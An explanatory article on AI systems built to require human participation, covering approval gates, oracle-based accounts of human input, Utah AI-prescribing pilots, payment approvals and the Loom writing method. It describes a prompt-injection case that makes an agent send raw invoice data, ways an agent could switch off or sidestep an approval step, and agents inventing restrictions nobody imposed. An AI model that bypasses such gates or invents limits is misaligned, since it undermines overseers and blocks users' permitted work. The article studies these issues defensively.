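# AI systems designed to need continuing human participation

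## What does it mean for an AI's output to require a person?

An AI system has a participation requirement if it does not produce an output, or its output does not take effect, until a person has contributed something. The contribution can be as small as a doctor's approval of a prescription or as large as most of the text of a report. Some proposals for safer AI deliberately include such a requirement. The rationale is that if a system cannot finish its work alone, people keep some control over it that they might otherwise lose as it grew more capable.

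The idea matters most for agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human help. Tool AI only supplies information or plans and leaves every action to people.

The case for required participation rests on three claims:

- The person's contribution is real. A doctor who approves a prescription has judged it, and has not merely clicked.
- Needing that contribution constrains the AI, so that it does less harm than a system free to go ahead alone.
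- The need lasts, even as the AI improves and as the cost of keeping a person involved becomes more annoying to whoever pays it.

These can fail separately. A doctor could read every prescription very carefully for two months, and then a software update could eliminate the doctor's role.

### Taking the person away

There is a simple test for a participation requirement. Take the person away, leave everything else running, and see whether the output still appears.

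Human feedback in training fails this test, which requires live participation, meaning a contribution that a person makes while the system is producing the output. Chatbot developers collect people's ratings of sample answers and train the model to produce answers like those rated highly. The raters influence everything the model later writes, but they do so beforehand, and the model can then answer without them. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems in which people and machines make decisions together, draws a similar boundary by excluding systems where the person is purely a teacher.

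A supervisor who watches and may step in can be mistaken for a participant because they are present while the system acts. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while an Uber employee sat at the wheel, able to brake or take over. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*), and the job had required no action from the employee in that time. Supervision allows an action to proceed when the person does nothing, whereas a participation requirement prevents it.

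A medical pilot in Utah shows both arrangements in one product. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that its app would prescribe acne treatments there. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two licensed physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches the patient. Remove the physicians and the AI can still draft, but no patient gets anything. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards. Remove that physician and the prescriptions keep arriving. (The later review may still catch a mistake in time to help the patient. It just isn't something the prescription had to wait for.)

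Removing the patient would also stop the prescription, because patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, but almost any program needs somebody to start it and feed it data. The test therefore counts only people who contribute between the request and the output. A system that asks for approval doesn't need anyone if it goes ahead by default when nobody answers within, say, an hour.

An AI system can also require a person for only some cases. Punzi and colleagues describe a family of systems, which they call "Learn to Abstain", where a routing step assigns each case to either the machine or a person. Handing a decision to a person is called deferral. Such a system needs people only for the cases it defers, so the routing step determines when a person is required.

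### The person as an oracle

A system can pass the removal test and still leave the person almost nothing to decide. Chiodo and colleagues describe how much the person can change the output using a concept from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot calculate.

The device is the oracle machine, an ordinary program that can also write down a question and receive an answer, in a single step, from a source outside itself. Mathematicians call that source the oracle, and they study what the program could compute with its answers without considering how it works. Researchers on AI debate, a method in which AI systems argue over an answer so that a judge can check it more easily, had already treated people as the oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) treats a set of natural-language instructions as the program and human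 judgement as the oracle. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) does the same but makes the answers random, so that the same question can get a different answer the next time, which is closer to how people behave. Both papers also let the oracle stand for other outside feedback, so the notation doesn't distinguish a person's answer from a search engine's.

(The vocabulary has a trap in it. An "Oracle AI", as *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) defines it, is an AI that only answers questions. There the machine is the oracle. Here the person is.)

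Chiodo and colleagues call the person an oracle, meaning someone whose answers the developer can't write in advance. If the developer knew how the person would respond, the program could contain the response and wouldn't need the person. The answers don't have to be right, or even consistent. The person may be tired, may have learned something since yesterday, or may choose the day's moral outlook by flipping a coin in the morning. Chiodo and colleagues allow one exception, where the person contributes standing rather than information because law or morality demands that a human answer, even if a machine seemingly could.

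The rest of the account depends on its definition of a real query as a question whose answer changes the set of possible outputs. In its example, a program has to guess a whole number *n*, where *n* = *m* + *k* and nothing more is known about *m* or *k*. If the program asks only whether *m* is even, the answer rules out no value of *n*. If it then asks whether *k* is even, the two answers together determine whether *n* is even, so the question about *k* is a real query. It would not have been one without the question about *m*. Whether a question is a real query therefore depends on the whole computation, and nobody can tell by reading the question alone.

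With real queries in hand, the authors define three classes.

- In *trivial monitoring* the program computes a total function, meaning that it reaches a result for every input unaided. It makes no real queries.
- In *endpoint action* the program does its work, puts one real query to the person, and stops. The person's answer finishes the job. This corresponds to a many-one reduction: a problem *A* reduces to a problem *B* if some computable function *g* turns every case *x* of *A* into a case *g*(*x*) of *B* with the same answer. The program computes *g*, and the person supplies the answer.
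- In *involved interaction* the program can put many real queries, compute further after each answer, and let earlier answers determine later questions. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, and the number of questions need not have a limit fixed beforehand.

Whether a program can use an answer in further steps or must return it as final matters more than it seems. For example, the halting problem is the question of whether a given program ever stops. Anyone with an oracle for "does it run forever?" can settle it by asking once and swapping yes for no. A many-one reduction must return the oracle's answer unchanged, and mathematicians have proved that no choice of *g*, the function that turns the original question into one for the oracle, gets around this.

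### One prescription, three designs

Suppose an AI drafts prescriptions for skin complaints, and a doctor works with it.

A monitored prescribing system reads the patient's answers and photographs, chooses a gel, and sends the prescription to the pharmacy. The doctor watches the cases on a screen and can switch the system off, but has no part in deciding what it prescribes.

As an endpoint system, the AI prepares three treatments, perhaps labelled strongest, gentlest and cheapest, and then stops. The doctor determines the prescription by picking one, but can only choose from that list. If the AI has mistaken rosacea for acne, all three options may be wrong, and the screen might not show the mistake.

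With involved interaction, the AI might begin by asking the doctor whether the redness looks like acne or rosacea. The answer decides what it works out next and therefore what it asks next: whether this patient will put up with weeks of dry skin, say, or what went wrong with the last treatment. The doctor can change the diagnosis, the considerations that count, and even the kind of output, which might turn out to be a referral and no drug at all. (Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner as their own example, and at this level it may end up advising the traveller to take the train.)

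The number of questions an AI asks is a misleading measure of how much its output requires a person. An AI that always asks the same ten questions in the same order seems to be having a conversation, but it could print all ten on one form and lose nothing. Chiodo and colleagues place such a system between endpoint action and involved interaction, much closer to endpoint action.

Plain approval, where the doctor sees one finished prescription and says yes or no, is hard to place in this scheme. The paper classes a driver who can only take or ignore a single proposed route as a monitor, but its discussion of legal responsibility describes a person at the endpoint approving the machine's output. Whether the output requires that person depends on what counts as the output. Approval doesn't change the text of the prescription, but it determines whether a pharmacy will ever fill it. For safety,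 the effect in the world seems the better thing to track, and by that standard an approval gate, a point at which an action stops until a person accepts or rejects it, is a participation requirement. The requirement is limited, because the doctor's knowledge can affect the outcome only through that choice. Punzi and colleagues write the overseer's role as a function that takes the case, the machine's prediction and the person's own expertise and returns either accept or reject.

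Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, partly on mathematical grounds. For a given person, a program that can query them repeatedly can solve more problems than one that gets a single final answer. A design that saves all human input for the end therefore needs a more competent person to reach the same result. This argument concerns what a person and machine could do together in principle, not how well a real doctor would answer a question after answering dozens of others. They list fatigue among the ways these arrangements fail.

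The three classes also do not distinguish between kinds of human contribution. A person contributes human judgement by evaluating or choosing among things the AI has proposed, and human authorship by writing, editing or steering the content. A doctor who picks from three treatments is exercising judgement, while one who fills in a dose that the AI left blank is exercising authorship, though both act once and at the end. Long interactions vary in the same way. Answering forty yes-or-no questions may require only judgement, whereas a person using a co-writing system supplies or redirects the text.

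### Structure and policy

Showing that a person is in the loop is easy, Chiodo and colleagues observe, while showing how much the system will actually ask of that person is hard. A program could refuse to continue until the doctor has typed in the sum of 1 and 1. It would pass the removal test, and the doctor would have contributed nothing that the machine lacked. A program could also ask a serious question and then ignore the answer, or act against it. (An ignored answer cannot change the output, so by the authors' own definition the question would hardly count as a real query. But an outsider would have to inspect the rest of the program to find that out.)

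Even a person's real contribution may be required only temporarily. The requirement is structural when the system lacks something it needs for the output and must get it from a person, such as the dose that the drafting program cannot choose. It is a policy or a setting when the system could finish alone but somebody has decided that it must wait for a person for now.

In the Utah pilots, policy requires a person. Nolla's AI writes complete prescriptions from the first patient onwards, and physicians must approve them during one stage of the schedule. According to a company blog post quoted by ABC News, Nolla can leave that stage once it meets safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and gets the state's written approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with Nolla,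 runs for twelve months and lets the parties amend the safety protocol in a signed document. The limits on what the AI may prescribe seem to be built into the system. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports the company's statement that the system can select only from preapproved treatment pathways and cannot improvise.

On the oracle account, a person belongs in the computation because nobody can write the person's answers in advance, but an agreement rate measures how close a system comes to doing that. Nolla says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, above the 95% required for the system to issue prescriptions without them. At exactly 95%, if the rate held, a physician would object to about 25 of 500 prescriptions, and in the second stage those objections come after the patient has the prescription.

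Other Utah pilots follow the same pattern. According to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must review Legion Health's first 250 requests before they are sent, and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them for the pilot to move on. Physicians then review the next 1,000 retrospectively, and after that only a monthly sample. Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, has a similar plan. In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging officials to suspend the pilot. The officials declined, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explained that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill decision. The response also describes later phases in which the AI's renewals would no longer wait for that review, so the officials defended the pilot by citing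 a requirement that will be removed if it goes well.

A policy that requires a person can still be useful. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, every Doctronic request still needed a practitioner's authorisation about three months after launch. Developers can also remove a structural requirement by retraining the model or adding the missing part, but that takes more work than dropping a policy, which needs only a decision and perhaps a signature. An agent with access to its own settings might be able to switch off an approval step, but it would find it much harder to give itself an ability it lacks.

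## How do designs that require human approval before action work?

In designs that require human approval, an AI system works out what to do and a person decides whether it happens. Some of these systems only produce plans. Others act without approval until they reach a step that someone has marked as important.

### Tools and open agencies

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of advanced AI, hoped for an AI with goals so close to human ones that people could let it act on its own. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that switching on such a system would very probably end in disaster because its designers would be relying entirely on an untested theory. He preferred a system that doesn't act at all.

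Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them, and displays the best one. The user can change the settings, pick another route, or stay at home. He described the difference between a tool and an agent as one line of a two-line program. Both programs first calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a data set *D*. The agent then executes *A*, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects of *A* and the other actions that scored well. A programmer who can separate the two steps can choose either version of the second, and Karnofsky believed that most or all modern software allowed this separation.

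People carry out every action with tool AI, but how much they decide depends on whether they can understand the plan. A driver can look at a map and see that a route is silly, but somebody who follows a 200-step plan for a factory without understanding it decides very little.

One objection was that a useful tool would have to gather data, and gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect. He added that programmers could later let it skip particular human reviews of data collection, once those steps had proved to work. So even this early proposal included a way for good performance to erode the human role, much as the Utah pilots do. (The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools would be less intelligent and efficient than agents, which gives people a reason not to stop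 at tools.)

The open agency model lets machines carry out plans but separates execution from planning. In Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, several generative models propose plans, most of which go unused, and other models criticise and compare them. Separate systems then carry out the selected plan as a series of limited tasks, each with its own budget and schedule, and monitoring informs revisions. Drexler, then at Oxford, based the design on how organisations already handle big projects such as developing a drug.

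The post didn't make the role of people obvious. One commenter assumed the system would consult real humans on each decision, and withdrew the point after another explained that a model could do the evaluating. Drexler's March 2023 follow-up, *Role Architectures*, was more explicit, describing choice as "a human function" and having AI systems evaluate and explain the options. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* also has people choose among plans with help from AI advisers.

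The person in an open agency therefore makes fewer decisions than the user of a tool, and each decision covers much more. The person chooses a plan and can revise it when early results look wrong, because the systems carry it out in small steps. But Drexler notes that the architecture specifies roles but not what fills them, so capable models could in principle perform any or all of them. Planning and execution would still work if a model made the choice instead. In the terms of the previous section, having a human choose is a policy, although the separation of roles is structural.

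### Schulman's leash

In the short talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) considered a future in which alignment has mostly worked and AI systems do what people intend, and worried that people could lose control anyway. AI-run companies would decide faster than human-run ones and be easier to manage, so there would be strong economic reasons to hand more and more decisions to AI, perhaps in governments and armies too.

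He proposed to build capable systems with a limit on their own autonomy. He called it a leash, while admitting that the word was slightly wrong because the model itself would enforce the limit. It would work roughly like this:

1. The AI recognises that its next action is consequential. Schulman's examples are a transaction of high enough value and firing someone.
2. It stops and asks a person for approval.
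3. It explains the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, teaching the person whatever background they lack.
4. It may quiz the person to check that they have understood.
5. It acts if the person, now informed, agrees.

The teaching makes this more than an "Okay" button, and Schulman expected the teaching to be difficult. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes what such a quiz could contain when the action is a change to software. Before seeing the answers, the reviewer predicts which resources the change will affect, finds the way to undo it, and locates the evidence for the system's claim. The same work warns that these tasks don't establish a universal pass mark.

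Schulman's version also has a problem that a better quiz wouldn't fix. The AI picks the background material and tests the person on it, so if the AI misunderstands the situation, it could teach its mistake and then pass the person for repeating it.

Schulman called his own idea "deeply flawed". He expected a lot of pressure to drop the leash because it would slow things down. The more serious problem, he thought, was that once regulators became involved, every occupation would have a reason to lobby for rules that stopped AI from doing its work. New York's subway trains still have conductors, he said, because their union lobbied for them. Rules meant to keep people in control could end up protecting their jobs instead, and much of the benefit of AI would be lost. Still, he thought developers could start immediately, since an assistant that asks before spending money or giving a password to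 another site also protects its user from phishing.

Tests from 2026 suggest that models enforce their own limits unevenly. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged whether to go ahead with a proposed action or ask the user, and in the other it had to do the task itself with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when it was doing the task, and for one of them the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Yet when a written policy settled the question, the three models tested on such cases were right between 97.3% and 100% of the time. A self-enforced limit looks fairly dependable where somebody has spelled out when to ask, but Schulman's leash requires the model to ask in situations that nobody has spelled out.

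### Gates that the system cannot skip

In *LERA*, the independent researcher Jing (Linda) Liu (2026) argues that human judgement governs a system only if it comes before execution and the system cannot bypass it. An emergency stop fails the first condition because it works only after the action has begun. Many approval procedures fail the second because staff in a hurry can waive them or fill in the record afterwards.

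Liu describes most current systems as "Default-Execute", meaning that they go ahead unless something interrupts them, and proposes "Default-Block" instead. One component judges whether the system may act at all. A second keeps every route to action closed until it receives a valid signal from the first. She compares this to a circuit breaker, which lets no current through until somebody closes it, however much power the station can generate. She deliberately accepts the delay where an action can't be undone.

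By her second condition, Schulman's leash isn't a proper gate, because the model could fail to ask. Working systems often put the gate in software around the model, but they still have to stop the agent from altering it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which coding agents help scientists run large computations. An agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but it must ask before editing anything else in the user's home directory, partly because a write to its own configuration could change its permissions. An agent could also get approval for one action and then take another. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed a gate that ties each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checks again if any of them changes.

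LERA does not specify who or what does the judging. Liu thinks that at present only people and the institutions they run can bear responsibility for irreversible harm, but her architecture lets whoever governs the system choose the judge. A system with a second AI as the judge would satisfy both conditions without needing a person. Liu describes the architecture in the paper but does not build or test it there.

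In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Puxue Tan (2026) proposes a framework for safety-critical engineering that divides a job into small units and sets how AI may take part in each. If a reliable automatic check exists, an AI's work can go through on that check alone. "Type C" units are those where no such check exists, or where regulation or professional responsibility demands a named individual. No work from a Type C unit is released without a recorded act by an identified, authorised person.

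That act takes one of two forms. Under "assist", the person produces the drawing or decision, and the AI's material stays in the file, labelled as advice. Under "adjudicate", the AI produces a draft and the person explicitly accepts it, perhaps after changing it. Either way, the record must show who the person was, what authority they had, what they did, which parts came from an AI, and the reasons and evidence behind the decision. If the organisation can't meet one of these obligations, for example because it has no reviewer, the unit is "NOT READY" and people do the work as they did before, without the AI.

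Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, split into 17 units. An AI-written program for the part's geometry passed 23 automatic checks and proceeded without needing human approval. The stress results also looked good. But the evidence that a finer simulation grid would give the same answer didn't meet the preset standard, so those criteria were left to engineering judgement. Focusing human attention where the evidence is insufficient seems better than reviewing all 17 units equally.

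### A large payment

Suppose that a company's AI agent handles invoices from suppliers, and one arrives for $40,000.

Something has to trigger the gate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule, under which the agent goes to a person if any of three conditions holds:

*p* < *τ*, or the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or cost > *B*

Here *p* is the estimated probability of success, *τ* is a confidence threshold, and *B* is the amount the agent may spend without approval. If the company sets *B* at $5,000, the invoice needs human approval no matter how confident the agent is.

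The agent may also need to stop because it lacks information. In a worked example from *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a user asks an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus. A first checkpoint blocks the payment because two employees match and the user hasn't given a reason. Once the employee is identified, a second checkpoint blocks the payment again because the conversation contains no explicit approval. The same two questions could arise with the invoice if the company had two supplier accounts with similar names. A user who answers "the second one" has identified the account but hasn't yet agreed to pay.

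The reviewer then sees an approval screen. A plain one might show the supplier's name, the amount and two buttons. Hossain and colleagues would have the screen quote the user's original instruction word for word and show the exact payment as recorded by a separate monitor, rather than as described by the agent. One sentence would then state what the payment does, given everything that led up to it, such as "This pays an account that first appeared in Tuesday's email." The reviewer could open the records behind that sentence, and any gaps in them would be visible.

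*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, specifies what happens after a person is asked to approve a payment. The payment continues if the person approves and ends if they refuse. If nobody answers in time, the organisation's settings determine whether it ends or stays on hold. Ending it treats silence as refusal, while holding it may mean paying the supplier late. The company still needs a person to approve the payment under either setting.

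A refusal leaves the invoice unpaid, and an agent tasked with settling invoices might look for another way to pay it. Tan's records deal with this in general terms by allowing for specifying in advance what happens if an AI's work fails to pass a gate, such as a new attempt, manual work or a referral to someone else.

Payment companies also let people approve purchases in advance. AP2, a protocol that Google announced for purchases by AI agents, has two kinds of mandate. A closed mandate authorises a specific amount for one finalised purchase, while an open mandate sets limits, such as a budget, within which the agent can spend later. PayPal calls these two situations "human-present" and "human-not-present". If the $40,000 falls within a budget that a manager signed in January, no one has to review it in March. According to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an article by the law firm Davis Wright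 Tremaine, the first question in a dispute would be whether the agent acted within its authority. That authority can be implied, as when a shopper tells an agent to place the regular grocery order every Sunday.

### What counts as consequential?

These designs depend on someone first deciding which actions need approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people can't approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends basing checkpoints on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, with looser requirements for agents that prove reliable.

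*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which rules block dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person for approval. The designer sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. Too many prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people click without thinking, while too few allow irreparable damage.

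Designers disagree about doubtful cases. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people and agents share a web browser and other tools, has a model decide whether an action needs approval and instructs it to say yes when unsure. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of the same kind of decision, tells the model that reaching a point of commitment doesn't justify a question unless the action is also risky, for example because it is destructive, costly, hard to reverse, or visible outside the organisation. The PegasusAI platform avoids much of the guesswork by basing the decision mostly on where an action takes place. Reading never needs approval, nor do edits inside the project, but submitting a job always does.

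Vague instructions about approval can lead AI agents to invent restrictions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined notes that agents write for whichever agent takes over the task, and found that some contained restrictions no one had imposed. It traced many of these to one sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval." The agents guessed which actions it meant and recorded their guesses as rules. The researchers replaced the sentence with one saying that only actions named in the rules or in the user's request needed approval. Among 1,862 matched pairs of notes, 76 had an invented restriction only under the old sentence and 14 only under the new one.

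Precise rules are hard to write because people don't agree on what they should say. Pochampally asked three computer science students to label 156 short scenarios according to whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79. When the instruction no longer covered the action, such as moving a meeting when the user had asked only for a review of the calendar, the students' votes for going ahead fell from 81% to 53%. The models' choices shifted far more, by 78 to 100 percentage points. The models treated the limits of the request as strict, while the students often thought a sensible assistant would go ahead anyway.

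Even a precise rule can miss a harm that is split across several actions. If only payments above $5,000 need approval, a $40,000 invoice can be paid in eight payments of $5,000 without anyone approving it. The company could catch this by keeping a running total for each supplier, but it would still miss payments split among several suppliers with the same owner.

Hossain and colleagues give an example where even the total would reveal nothing. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to use the tool, and the file name looks unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's instruction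 to share only the totals.

Their remedy is a monitor that tracks where everything came from. When the agent writes a file, the monitor assumes that the file descends from every input used to make it, even if some of those inputs contributed nothing. Before an action with outside effects, it compares this history with the user's restrictions and returns one of three answers: allowed, violation, or unknown because the record is incomplete. The monitor caught 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions without a human reviewer, harmful effects from one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A gate good enough to show people the right evidence may also be able to block some actions without them.

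### What an approval guarantees

The strongest case for approval gates is the modest claim that a working gate prevents any covered action unless someone with authority has agreed to it. An engineer could still approve a weak wing with every record in order. Tan says explicitly that having authority doesn't make a person correct, and makes no claim about how often Type C work is right. Liu also sets aside the quality of judgement as a separate problem.

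Hossain and colleagues measured how much agreement and correctness can differ. They had 80 volunteers use one of four screens to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed, half of which were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
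| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen's advantage over the full log could be chance, since the range of plausible differences included zero. Reviewers with either of those two screens approved 7 harmful requests out of 30 when the harm depended on a chain of several steps.

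A gate can be worth having even at these rates, but the price depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one request in a hundred were harmful and reviewers behaved as they did in the study, then out of 1,000 requests the best screen would stop seven or eight of the ten harmful ones and hold up about 140 legitimate ones. The short description would stop four or five and hold up about 80. For a $40,000 payment that might be a good bargain. For renaming a file it would be absurd. (Real reviewers would probably do worse, because people who hardly ever see a bad request have less reason to look for one.)

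Whether a gated AI improves on the way people did the work before is a harder question. Tan derives a condition for automatic gates. Suppose that rejected cases go to a backup process that handles them as well as the old process would have. Then the share of all cases that come out right changes by at least

*P* × (*q* − *η* − *γ*)

where *P* is the share of cases the gate lets through and *q* is how often the old process would have got those same cases wrong. The other two terms are the gate's failures among the cases it lets through: *η* is the share that break the written specification, and *γ* is the share that meet the specification but not the real need behind it. With *P* at 80%, *q* at 5%, *η* at 2% and *γ* at 1%, the gain is at least 1.6 percentage points. A gate that admits only easy cases can make things worse, because the old process rarely failed on those.

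Tan offers no such comparison for human approval. Nothing in a Type C record limits how often the approver is wrong. A person who rejects an AI's draft and takes over has already seen the draft, so they may do the job differently than if they had started fresh. Competent engineers may also disagree about whether a result meets the requirement. An organisation could, and probably should, count its reviewers' mistakes, but the count would describe only those reviewers using those particular screens.

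Even the modest guarantee has a gap, because reviewers agree to the action as the screen describes it. In the auditor example, a reviewer who clicks "approve" has authorised sending report.csv, and the log will record that. But the same reviewer had forbidden anyone to send the raw invoice rows and never changed their mind about that.

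## How do designs that make the person an author work?

An approval gate lets a person decide whether something happens, but by then the AI has already worked out what it will be. Other designs bring the person in earlier, while the content is still taking shape. *Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a pseudonymous researcher who writes as janus, makes the fullest case for this. They wanted to speed up alignment research without relying on autonomous agents to do it. Their plan was for a person to steer a language model so closely that it works almost as an extension of the person's own thinking. They call the combination a cyborg. (It doesn't take surgery, although the more speculative later stages include brain recordings.)

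### A model that only continues text

The design uses a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given an opening, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Developers make chatbots by training base models further to answer questions helpfully.

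A base model can be a strange thing to use. Type in "What is the capital of Peru?" and it might continue with "Lima", or with nine more geography questions, because documents that begin with a question are sometimes quizzes. Dupuis and janus list four weaknesses:

- Goal-directedness: the text follows patterns from the training data and doesn't head towards a result.
- Long-term coherence: the model sees a limited stretch of text, and whatever it has written counts as evidence about what comes next. One wrong answer makes more wrong answers likely, since the document now looks like the kind that contains mistakes.
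- Grounding in reality: the model has no reliable way to tell what day it is unless the prompt includes the date.
- Robustness: small oddities build on each other until the text no longer resembles anything in the training data.

Most developers would treat these as faults and try to train them away. Dupuis and janus describe them as the "missing pieces" of a dangerous agent, so anyone who fixes them is helping to build one. They apply this argument even to an AI that only answers questions. Such a system would have to aim at correct answers, keep track of long chains of sub-questions and have access to current facts, so research on it would supply much of what an agent needs. If they are right, Karnofsky's tool AI has the same problem.

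These designs leave the model as it is and have a person supply what it lacks. The person knows what the text is for, remembers how it began, and knows what day it is. Some of the model's faults then become useful. A model with no fixed view can take up any line of thought, and one whose quality varies wildly will occasionally produce something excellent, which the person can pick out. Dupuis and janus suggest that people think of themselves as research assistants who help a brilliant but very erratic colleague stay on task.

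### Loom

The method began in 2020, when janus was playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used OpenAI's GPT-3. janus found that GPT-3's first attempt at a passage was usually far worse than what it could produce after enough retries, each of which took 15 seconds. Often several attempts were worth continuing, but the game had no way to branch. janus saved the alternatives in linked documents until there were too many to manage, and eventually built a program called Loom to handle them.

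Loom works like this:

1. The user writes an opening, or loads an old one.
2. The model writes several continuations, which Loom shows as branches from the same point. janus averages fewer than five but sometimes asks for 100 or so.
3. The user reads them and picks one, perhaps changing a word or typing the first half of the next sentence.
4. The model continues from there, and the next choice usually comes within a paragraph.
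5. If the text goes wrong, the user prunes that branch, returns to an earlier point in the tree, and grows a different one.

janus's largest tree runs to about 10,000 pages, and its longest single branch to about 300. janus types very little of this and contributes mostly by choosing.

Choosing between branches steers the text as well as keeping up its quality. Suppose a researcher is writing about why a safety test might miss a dangerous model, and the text has reached the words "The test fails when". The AI system offers four branches. One is about a model that recognises the test, another is about a badly written scoring rule, a third is about bored staff, and the fourth drifts into a story about a school exam. If the researcher picks the scoring rule, the rest of the piece will probably be about scoring rules, even though the AI system came up with the idea.

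It isn't always clear whether the person or the model is deciding. Before Loom existed, a character in one of janus's stories mentioned a "Loom Space". janus branched the story and steered another character into asking about it. Later in one branch, the model wrote an operating manual for a device that wove possible timelines together, and the manual described roughly the interface janus had wanted. janus had been selecting for something on that theme, but hadn't planned on a manual.

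### Forty bits

One crude way to measure how much the person determines is to count information. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among *k* equally likely options carries log₂ *k* bits, so:

- one approval carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit
- 20 choices among four branches carry 20 × log₂ 4 = 40 bits

Forty bits can single out one path from 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The approver's one bit decides between this document and no document.

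Both figures are upper limits. An approver who says yes 98% of the time supplies about 0.14 bits per decision, because the answer is usually easy to guess. A Loom user who takes the first of four branches 90% of the time, and divides the rest evenly among the other three, supplies about 12.5 bits over 20 choices.

Showing more branches increases the reading faster than it increases the information in each choice. A choice among 100 branches carries about 6.6 bits, a little over three times as much as a choice among four, but takes 25 times as much reading. Typing is more efficient. If roughly a thousand different words could sensibly come next, writing one of them provides about 10 bits, as much as five choices among four branches. This may be why janus could do so much with half-sentences and single words.

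Still, 40 bits is tiny compared with the information in a whole document. In a 2,000-word text, if the random picks from the model's predictions contribute, say, 3 bits per word, they contribute 6,000 bits in total. janus ran into this limit in practice, and could control any feature of the text but only a limited number at once.

The larger problem with the count is that it measures choice but not understanding. Someone who chose branches by rolling a four-sided die 20 times would supply the full 40 bits without reading anything, while a careful writer with predictable tastes would supply fewer. The branches may differ only in wording, or they may all contain the same mistake, as when a patient has rosacea and all three suggested treatments are for acne. A person can also pick a paragraph because it reads well and miss an assumption that the next ten pages depend on.

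### Where the planning happens

The safety argument starts from the idea that an agent is powerful because its preferences keep influencing its thinking. A single step of thought that serves some goal achieves very little, but many steps in the same direction add up. Dupuis and janus argue that nothing in a base model keeps pushing toward a goal in this way, since the model predicts the text it is given and doesn't make a worse prediction now to bring about some later text. If the person does all the steering, only the person's preferences accumulate over the course of the work. An automated research assistant would add its own preferences, hidden in a neural network where people can't properly inspect them.

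This is a good reason to prefer Loom to an agent with unknown goals, but the claim that only the person steers is too strong. One commenter who was excited about the proposal pointed out that steering also happens within the text the model writes, and that characters in that text can appear to pursue goals. This is expected, since a model that predicts human writing has to predict people with plans. The model also determines which branches the person sees. If all four branches lean the same way, the person may well end up there even after 20 careful choices.

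The removal test also gives an awkward result for Loom. Without the person, the base model can go on writing, but the text loses the purpose the person was supplying. So the need for a person is structural only for text that serves a purpose, and only while the model can't keep to a purpose by itself.

Models can now act as agents, at least for many tasks. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, dates the shift from chatbots to agents to around the start of that year. AI in general therefore now has the pieces that Dupuis and janus wanted to leave out. They argued partly that researchers shouldn't hasten the arrival of such systems, but that argument mostly no longer applies, because using only a base model today delays them very little.

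Choosing to write with a base model can still matter for the work itself, because the person reads the text a paragraph at a time and can redirect it at any point. There is also less reason to suspect that a goal acquired in later training has shaped the whole text. But this protects only that document and has no effect on the agents that other people run.

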